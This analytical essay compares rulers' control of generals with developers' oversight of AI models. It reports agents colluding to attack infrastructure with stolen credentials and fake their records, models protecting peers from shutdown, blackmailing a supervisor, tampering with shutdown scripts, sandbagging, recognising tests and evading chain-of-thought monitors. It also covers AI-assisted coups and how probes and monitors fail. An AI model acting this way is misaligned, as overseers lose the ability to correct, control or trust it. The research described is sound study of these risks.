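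Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 66 as having a broader interest in shared equipment or login credentials, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, although it was one of the models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

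### The agents that did not attack

Wijk and colleagues don't break down what the other 500 or so agents on the board did. The agents' other projects included faking records of their own actions, swapping the test programs for easier ones, finding out how the grader worked and building shared tools. Some agents had finished or crashed before the attack began. The 500 were therefore not a group of objectors. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around that time joined the attack, at least briefly.

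Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third reasoned that its "task [was] impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. In the Gunpowder Plot, by contrast, someone sent Lord Monteagle a letter of warning.

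A single objection could still stop a plan if the other agents respected it. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access and invited the board to object. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But objections didn't end the attack. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same time, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

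The seizure condition helps explain why so many took part. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it worked honestly or cheated unsuccessfully. If its score was its only goal, these outcomes were equally bad for it (C equalled L), so the threshold was zero and any chance of success was enough to justify cheating. Many of the agents also sought credentials and equipment because these might be useful, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

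This doesn't fully explain why agents helped one another. Human conspirators are often tempted to let others take the risks and then share in the benefits, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this. OpenAI points to its training as a likely reason. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that this habit spread to improvised channels, where some training runs then rewarded it. In one run that contributed to the research model, total unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Loyalty between copies can therefore be a trained habit, and developers could try to train against it.

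OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it is another sign of how much a model's behaviour depends on context.

### Models that protect other models

The agents on the board mostly helped one another to cheat. In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published evidence that models will also protect one another from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports this behaviour in every model they tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, though nobody had given them that goal. The models deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to share their overseers' aims and copied weights elsewhere. Toback (2026), in *I’m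 Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, describes a scenario in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models could be imitating the human wish to protect family members or strangers, could have a general aversion to harming other agents, or could be showing "something resembling AI solidarity". In a coup, a model that imitates human sympathy might protect people just as readily, while solidarity among AI systems would give models from different companies a reason to take the same side.

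Peer-preservation also matters for oversight, because companies increasingly use one AI system to check another. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflating another model's score among the ways models protect their peers. A checker that did this would be a poor replacement for a human colleague who might report wrongdoing. But these scenarios are invented, and refusing to delete another model is very different from helping it take power.

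### Coups with AI helpers

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no human leader. By contrast, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a person or small group who deliberately uses AI systems to seize control of a state. It assumes that these systems are much more capable than those of 2025 and outperform leading experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

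Human soldiers, civil servants and workers can withdraw their support from a leader, but if AI systems and robots did their jobs, a head of state could demand that the machines obey him alone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurries to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which has priority. The robots would then carry out an illegal order in some situations. Strikes would also lose much of their force, and after a coup the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him.

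The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could have its AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, until models with that loyalty were running military equipment. No other human would need to know, and inspectors might not find it. The copies would almost certainly obey the head of the company, even if they behaved well towards everyone else.

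Exclusive access to the most capable AI systems would reduce the need for helpers in the army. A few executives or officials could have millions of copies of a model plan their strategy, design weapons or break into existing military systems. They might not need to control most of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. Making AI systems do what their developers want would not remove this danger, because the developers could be planning the coup.

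Forethought recommends rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the best systems, and strict limits on how many military AI systems one person can direct. It also recommends that governments buy from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of the independence that copying removes. Suppose four suppliers each provide five of the 20 helpers, and all copies from one supplier act alike. If each supplier's model independently complies with probability 0.9, all 20 helpers comply 66% of the time, compared with 90% for a single supplier. If each model is as likely to refuse as to comply, using four suppliers instead of one reduces the figure from 50% to 6%. Several suppliers therefore help most if their models are fairly likely to refuse.

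The calculation assumes that the plot needs every supplier. If any one supplier's systems were enough, having four suppliers would give the usurper more opportunities. If each model had a 50% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of the four would comply would be 94%. Governments would therefore also have to make sure that no supplier's systems could carry out a coup alone, and that the other suppliers' systems could stop them.

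Models from different suppliers might not be independent. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so a justification for a coup that persuaded one model might persuade several. If models from different companies also tended to protect one another, changing suppliers would help even less. Nobody has measured how strongly these models' responses are correlated when someone asks them to help seize power, though researchers could test this in simulations.

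### Training a model to refuse

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, points out that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and employees. Anthropic worries that replacing these people with AI systems would remove an important check. It wants Claude to provide a similar check by refusing to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

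Under the constitution, Claude should also treat its answers somewhat like policies. Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. This approach suits a model with many copies, because if the model wrongly decides that a coup is justified, every copy that receives the request may join, whereas a soldier who makes the same mistake adds only one person. Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe would therefore be useful for such a model even if the model were less biased than a human revolutionary.

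Anthropic currently gives human oversight priority over Claude's broader ethical judgement, but says this doesn't mean blind obedience. Claude may refuse to take part in something, but it shouldn't undermine people who have the proper authority to stop or correct Claude. Refusal alone can stop a coup, as when soldiers stay in their barracks. But a general whose regiment refuses has to find another regiment, while someone who controls a model's weights can train a compliant version and copy it into every post. Refusal then works as a check only if someone else with access to the training would notice and could stop the retraining.

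## Punishment, hostages and personal needs

Rulers couldn't retrain a reluctant general, so they could only change what loyalty was worth to him and what he would lose by being disloyal, which are C and L in the seizure condition. They offered high pay, pensions and titles, threatened prison or death, and sometimes kept his relatives at court. Most of these rewards and threats depend on needs that a language model doesn't have, since it doesn't get hungry, grow old or have children.

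### Pay and punishment

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modeled criminals as weighing the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. In the simplest version, to deter the crime, the chance of getting caught times the penalty has to exceed the gain. A clerk with a 10% chance of getting caught stealing $1,000 will stay honest if the penalty is worse for him than losing $10,000. In theory, a ruler could therefore hire fewer inspectors and punish more harshly instead. But criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence does.

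Harsh punishment can also backfire. The economist George Stigler pointed out that if minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault. In the historian Sima Qian's account, heavy rain delayed 900 Chinese conscripts in 209 BC. Their leaders reasoned that the penalty for arriving late was already death, so rebelling could bring nothing worse, and they started the revolt that led to the fall of the Qin dynasty. Sima Qian may have exaggerated the penalty, since Qin laws that archaeologists found in 1975 punish late labourers with reprimands and fines.

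A good job can serve as a threat too, because a worker can lose it. In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this to explain why firms might pay more than the going rate. Suppose a worker earns w, could earn u elsewhere, and would save effort worth e by shirking. If the firm catches and dismisses shirkers with probability q, she works honestly when q(w − u) is at least e, so the firm has to pay

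w ≥ u + e/q.

A firm has to pay agents more to keep them honest when they are harder to watch. With u = 100 and e = 5, a wage of 120 is enough if the firm catches one shirker in four, but it has to pay 200 if it catches only one in twenty.

Pensions give a disloyal agent more to lose. In AD 6 the emperor Augustus set up a treasury to pay retiring Roman soldiers, and a legionary who served out his term got 12,000 sesterces, about 13 years' pay. This worked only while soldiers trusted the state to keep its promise. When Augustus died in AD 14, legions on the Danube and the Rhine mutinied, partly because their commanders kept men in service long after their discharge was due. Titles and medals cost a ruler less, but they depend on the agent wanting status.

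### Hostages

A hostage may make a promise believable when no court can enforce it. Thomas Schelling discussed this old practice in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In 1983 Oliver Williamson applied it to business, where a firm can put up something it would lose by breaking a contract. Williamson argued that a good hostage matters a lot to the giver but little to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it.

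Japan's Tokugawa shoguns held hostages on a national scale through a system called alternate attendance. From 1635 they required lords, eventually more than 250 of them, to alternate between living in their own domains and in Edo (now Tokyo), usually for a year at a time. The lords' wives and heirs had to stay in Edo permanently. Guards on the main roads looked for guns going towards the city and women leaving it, because a lord planning a revolt would want to get his wife out first.

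A rebel would probably have lost his family even if his army won, so the hostages lowered W as well as L. The system also lowered his chance of success. Long processions and mansions in Edo used up a large part of a lord's income, and the shogun's officials could watch him in Edo every other year. No lord went to war against the shogunate for more than two centuries. In 1862 the shogunate let the families go home, and within six years an alliance led by the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū had overthrown it. The hostages' release can't explain the overthrow by itself, because foreign pressure had already weakened the shogunate by then.

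Hostages don't work if the giver cares too little about them or the holder can't bring himself to harm them. In 1152 King Stephen of England held the young son of John Marshal, a rebel baron. According to a verse biography of the boy, when Stephen threatened to hang him, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons. Stephen let the boy live. An AI system that regarded another copy as a perfectly good replacement for itself would be about as hard to threaten as John was.

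### What a model could lose

| Human lever | What it relies on | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| High pay or a pension | Needs that last a lifetime | Money or computing time for its own aims, if it has any |
| Honours | The status drive | Praise, which may be worth nothing to it |
| Prison | A limited number of years | Loss of tools and access |
| Death | Fear of dying | Deletion of the weights |
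| Relatives at court | Love of particular people | Possibly a threat to other models |

Stopping an instance is not much like an execution if someone keeps the weights, because the model can run again exactly as before. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall contrasts AI with a rabbit, which has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. Every few days it replaces the lining of its gut, using food that the lining absorbed. A file of weights doesn't have to rebuild itself to last, so we can't assume a model cares about survival as animals do.

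Training can, however, make a model act as if it cared about being shut down. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on sample answers that defended its continued operation, arguing that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested for this behaviour in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown or replacement. In one, the trained model argued clearly for its preservation, but it neither refused nor deceived anyone. A developer could in principle train a model to fear deletion and then use deletion as a threat, but the same fear would give the model a reason to resist being switched off.

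The nearest thing to a hostage might be another model, given the evidence of peer-preservation. *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a further test by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford. AI agents told to shut down another agent tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, and one called it attempted murder. The test doesn't show whether threatening one model could make another obey.

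Retraining has no real human equivalent. Punishment deters only people who expect it, whereas retraining changes a model whether or not the model expects it. Rewards in reinforcement learning also differ from wages, because they strengthen behaviour even in a model that doesn't want them. A developer's greatest power over a model therefore doesn't depend on threats. But if a model wants to keep its present aims, the prospect of retraining gives it a reason to hide them.

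### How models react to replacement

The best-known experiment on this is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Claude 4 learned from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Several models from other companies also resorted to blackmail.

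Most models still blackmailed the supervisor when the researchers gave them no specific goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. Protecting an assigned goal therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others questioned what the emails said about the replacement. But the scenario offered few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and an affair discovered just before a deadline resembles the plot of a thriller, so the models may have been continuing the story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

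Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran a simpler test with nobody to blackmail. Thirteen models solved maths problems one at a time. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down, but they could tamper with the script. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that it took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs.

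Other accounts of Palisade's tests give higher figures. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Grok 4 interfered about 90% of the time under a strengthened instruction, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) mentions rates of up to 97% for models explicitly told not to interfere. The difference may come from where the instruction was placed, since Palisade found that models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

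Thorstad has four objections to treating these results as evidence of a coming catastrophe. Nothing in the test would have caused serious harm, it was a single study of one task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model out of thirteen. The fourth is that clearer instructions can remove the resistance. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen and that it took priority over the task. All three then complied every time, even when the researchers said they would wipe the model and install a newer one.

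Being wiped is about the worst thing a developer can threaten a model with, yet it made no difference once the instructions were clear. The models also complied if the request came after they had finished the problems. They seem to have been protecting the task, as instrumental convergence predicts, rather than their own existence. This is reassuring about their motives in this test, but developers still have to foresee every situation in which a task might conflict with an order.

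Newer models show the same sensitivity. In October 2026 the Chinese safety organization Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a similar series of maths problems. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model disabled the shutdown script in 39% of trials when given only a warning, and in 2.56% when given a clear order to allow the shutdown. In other tests it changed settings to get around a restriction and then restored them, so an inspector who looked only afterwards might have found nothing. In Becker's terms, this lowers the chance of getting caught, and heavier penalties do little to make up for a lower chance.

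A model's reluctance to be replaced can also show up in its advice. *Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 benchmark in which a model judges a software upgrade, sometimes as the system in use and sometimes as its proposed successor. Some models invented switching costs when they were the system in use, then dismissed the same costs when they were the successor. A test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command would miss this bias.

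### How Anthropic reduced the blackmail

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test. The company achieved this by retraining the models, not by threatening them. It thinks the behaviour came mainly from pretraining, and that later training failed to discourage it because that training was mostly ordinary chat without tools.

Training on examples in which a model resisted similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the same answers to include the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement with far less data by training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

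Anthropic produced these figures for its own models, using a test that is now famous enough for models to recognize. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored near zero for blackmail after training on similar scenarios, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions.

### When threats cause the conflict

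A threat can backfire by giving an agent a reason to fight. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude that corresponds to desperation, and strengthening it made the model more likely to blackmail someone to avoid shutdown. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about more capable systems without assuming that those systems have emotions.

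Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that have their own aims and could win a conflict with humanity, but not with certainty. Current law treats such a system as property. If its aims differ from its owner's, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it. Threatening to punish it for rebelling does little more to deter it, because it already expects the worst, like the conscripts in Sima Qian's story.

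Their model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides do best together by cooperating, but each does better individually by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A legal right not to be deleted would be an obvious but fragile remedy. In Salib and Goldstein's example, it lets an obedient AI keep 1,500 while humans exploit it and get 3,500. The AI obeys because rebelling against humans who exploit it would bring only 1,000. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. No division would then satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Humans would also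 be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every protection reduces their payoff, and an AI that foresaw this might attack anyway.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which companies already have. An AI might provide a cure for a disease in exchange for computing time to use for its own purposes. Each trade would benefit both sides, so peace would become more valuable the longer it lasted.

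Suppose trade adds 300 a year to each side's payoff, and each side values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. The trade is then worth 300/(1 − 0.9) = 3,000 in total, which raises the value of peace to 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But if one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking too, because otherwise it gets nothing. Contracts therefore make peace a stable outcome without guaranteeing that the two sides will reach it.

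Property also gives an AI more resources to use in a conflict, so it can raise p along with C. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity at no risk might not need anything from people. Contracts also require a party who can be held to them. If a model's aims change with its prompt, or a million copies share its weights, it isn't obvious who owns the money.

Smaller deals would not require new laws. A developer could offer a model payment for admitting to aims that the developer wouldn't want it to have, or for doing honest work on safety. Some researchers suggest granting any wish that is harmless and takes few resources, as long as nobody catches the model undermining its developer's control. A model that wanted only a high score from its grader, for example, would take almost no resources to satisfy.

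Like other rewards for loyalty, such gifts would work best on a model that already wanted little from power. But satisfying a model's harmless wishes might make it lazier, or give a more dangerous wish more influence over its behavior.

The promise also has to be believable. Suppose the developer of the modest AI from the earlier table promises to raise C from 20 to 29. If the AI trusts the promise, its threshold for seizing power rises from 0.75 to about 0.98. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will pay, loyalty is worth 24.5 to it and the threshold is 0.86. A model has good reason for such doubts, because its developer controls nearly everything it reads and could invent a payment as easily as it could invent a supervisor's affair. Augustus's soldiers could ask the veterans whether they had been paid. Williamson's argument suggests that the developer should be the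 one to put up a hostage, perhaps by giving money to an independent trustee who would spend it as agreed. The model would still have to tell a real trustee from one invented for a test.

The developer has to find out what the model wants and whether it has kept its side of the deal. A model may say it wants nothing, either because this is true or because training has discouraged it from saying otherwise. A model that hoped to take over later would have good reason to ask for something easy to grant now. Developers could offer models real choices between rewards and check whether their preferences stay the same under different prompts, but a model that answered strategically could also pass this test.

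### Accountability and professional trust

*Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgement instead of following a checklist. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that we trust professionals with discretion because they are accountable as well as skilled. A patient can sue a surgeon, her hospital can fire her, and a regulator can take away her licence. Claude personally faces none of these consequences. They argue that the comparison so gives Claude credibility it hasn't earned, and that saying Claude "decided" something can draw attention away from the company that built it.

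Fear of punishment gives us no reason to trust a model. But accountability also removes bad practitioners and compensates victims, and neither requires the practitioner to fear anything. A developer can withdraw or retrain a faulty model everywhere it controls the weights, which is more than a medical board can do about every surgeon with the same bad habit. Courts can make the developer compensate victims. The company's owners and managers do have money, careers and freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment still works on them.

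Some professionals also have a lot of discretion and little to fear. Litigants can't sue a US federal judge for damages over a ruling, Congress can't cut her pay, and the Senate has only ever removed eight such judges. The legal system relies instead on choosing judges carefully, making them explain their decisions and letting higher courts overturn their rulings. Companies could check an AI system's decisions in a similar way if the reviewers were competent to judge them and could undo the mistakes, which is often possible with a bank transfer but not with a leaked secret.

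## What rulers could know of intentions, and what inspection shows of a model

A ruler needs to know which generals would join a coup before it happens, because a plot he discovers early has little chance of success (p in the seizure condition). Reviewing decisions afterwards doesn't help him once a coup has succeeded. Rulers have rarely had this knowledge, and some of the most feared were among the worst informed.

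### Why fear keeps rulers ignorant

In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe describes the problem that a dictator who commands praise can't tell whether people admire him or are only obeying. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests sent Nero all their prizes for the lyre, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. People tell a ruler less when they have more to fear from him, so greater power can leave him less secure. Wintrobe (2001) argues that dictators therefore can't rely on repression alone.

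Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put this into a formula. Let a be the probability that a ruler is popular, judged before he appears in public, and let q be the probability that people cheer him even though he is unpopular. If people always cheer a popular ruler, the probability that he is popular, given that they cheered, is

a / (a + (1 − a)q).

Suppose the prior probability that a subject is loyal, a, is 0.4, and that loyal subjects always cheer. If the probability that a disloyal subject cheers, q, is 0.2, as in a mild regime, seeing someone cheer raises the probability that they are loyal to 77%. In a harsh regime where q is 0.9, it rises only to 43%, so the ruler learns almost nothing. In late 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, where tens of thousands had cheered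 him in 1968. This time people jeered, which visibly shocked him, and he was dead within four days.

More repression doesn't always make a ruler less secure, however. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that it also makes security forces easier to mobilize, so a very repressive ruler can treat every crowd as hostile and survive. In their model, the ruler most likely to fall is repressive enough to make the cheers unreliable but still trusts them. His staff may not help him either, since Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up cut off from information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

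The economist Timur Kuran (1989) used the same kind of concealment to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised the world. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Suppose that in a village of ten, one person protests whatever happens, and the other nine will each join once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people, respectively, are already protesting. Only one person protests, and the government looks secure. If one of the two villagers who were waiting for two protesters decides to join after seeing only one, the other follows, and soon all ten are protesting.

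Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview for Persuasion that such events would be easy to foresee if people had their preferences written on their foreheads. He also said that people dislike hiding their preferences because doing so is a burden. Nobody has shown that it is a similar burden for a language model, so developers can't assume that a model hiding its preferences will eventually stop. But they can look for those preferences using methods that secret police could not use on people.

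### How developers inspect a model

Developers can read a model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes before it acts. They can also put the same weights through a staged temptation thousands of times, with no memory carried over between attempts, and compare successive versions of a model. A king could have someone offer a general a bribe, but the general would remember the offer and might guess who had sent it.

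Interpretability methods read what a model represents or computes from its internal activity. The simplest is a probe. Researchers record the model's activations h while it gives answers they know to be honest and answers they know to be deceptive. They find a direction w and a number b such that the score w·h + b is usually positive for the deceptive answers and negative for the honest ones. When the model is in use, the probe computes this score and raises an alarm if it passes a chosen limit. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. A probe can still miss deception that differs from its examples, or raise an alarm over something harmless that resembles them.

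Sparse autoencoders, which Wang and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment, don't need examples of deception. Researchers look at the text that activates each feature an autoencoder finds, and label the feature accordingly. An auditor can then see which features are active when the model answers an ordinary question, and investigate any that look out of place.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that produces a list of words. A model processes text in successive layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations there would affect the activations in the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then computed

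softmax(W · norm(Jh)).

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next word, after norm adjusts their scale. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model more likely to write at some point, even if it never does.

One of their experiments comes close to reading a model's preferences directly from its internal activity. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin an answer by choosing the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, but the word "BUT" appeared strongly in its internal activity. The signal was much weaker when the model began with the option it preferred.

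Reasoning monitors read a model's text instead of its activations. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another language model, checks this text and the model's actions for signs of trouble, such as a plan to hide a mistake, and can then alert a person or block the action. This works only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

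### What blind audits found

The fairest test of these methods is to hide something in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective.

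Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model do the auditing. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, resistance to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An investigator model questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

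The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target. Its best tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Methods that used internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the targets that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for those with the strongest training against confession. Sometimes a tool found the right clue and the investigator didn't understand it. In a model that faked solutions to programming tests, sparse autoencoders picked up features about competitive programming, but the investigator went on asking generic coding questions.

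These experiments also produced something like the dictator's dilemma without any fear. After the researchers trained their models not to confess, the models admitted their hidden behaviours far less often but kept the behaviours. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned its behaviour from examples and been penalized in training for confessing. A developer who punishes every sign of a bad aim may similarly end up with a model that keeps the aim but no longer shows it.

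Auditors can also accuse the wrong model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to underperform on some tests of ability unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one underperforming model, missed the other, and accused all three harmless ones. Probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the odd habits also set them off.

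The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct answer restored full performance in both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right. So removing the hidden behaviour was easier than identifying which models had it. Rulers had no such way to remove hidden intentions from their generals. With so few models and only one team of auditors, the study can't show how often such audits would fail.

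Gurnee and colleagues had clearer results with hidden aims. They applied their method to the chocolate model and found "reward" and "bias" among its leading internal words even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. They also used 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare four versions of a model from Anthropic's study of reward hacking. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the baseline but appeared after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. These words became more common after training that rewarded cheating and less common, though not absent, after safety training.

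However, Gurnee and colleagues knew what was wrong with these models and which words to look for. Taylor and colleagues warn that success under such conditions is weak evidence that a blind audit would have succeeded. All these studies also used models with planted problems. An aim that emerged by accident over months of training might leave fainter traces, or it might be easier to spot.

The word lists also have gaps. The method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and much of a model's processing never passes through the activity it reads. For example, in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a Spanish text and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude identified the text as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues think that a well-practised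 harmful habit could likewise bypass the part they can read. Nanda has reproduced some of their findings on an open model, so the method isn't limited to Claude.

### Models that recognize tests

A staged temptation is informative only if the model would behave the same way in a real one. A model that recognizes the test can pass it without being safe. According to results published in September 2025, the rate at which a model recognized tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run.

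Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, where it reads about a supervisor's affair and its own planned shutdown. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But before it had written a word, its internal activity contained "leverage" as it read about the affair, and also "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of the runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

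The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns for about 30 such words, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (7%). Recognizing the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, although it still refused in the other 93% of runs, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong. Suppressing the patterns may also have disturbed other reasoning, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company. But the result does show that a perfect score can hide a tendency to misbehave.

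Human officials behave well under inspection too. A minister who suspects that a bribe is a trap refuses it, and the king learns only that the minister is careful. The king can't remove the suspicion and offer the same bribe again, but developers can try to remove a model's suspicion and repeat the test. This is one of their largest advantages over rulers, provided they find all the patterns the model uses to recognize tests. If they find only some, the model could look safer than it is.

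### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers can also lose some of their access to a model's reasoning. A mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

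OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary text. It also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

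The problem also arises in models without instructions to hide. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's more detailed system card, which says Astra's scores also fell on the company's standard tests of whether the chain of thought contains evidence of misbehaviour. These tests include conditions in which OpenAI did nothing to change what the monitors could see. According to The Stack, the card calls the decrease "substantial".

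Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring. Human thoughts are naturally private, but developers partly decide how much of a model's reasoning people can read, and competition could push them towards less readable designs.

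### What an alarm or a pass is worth

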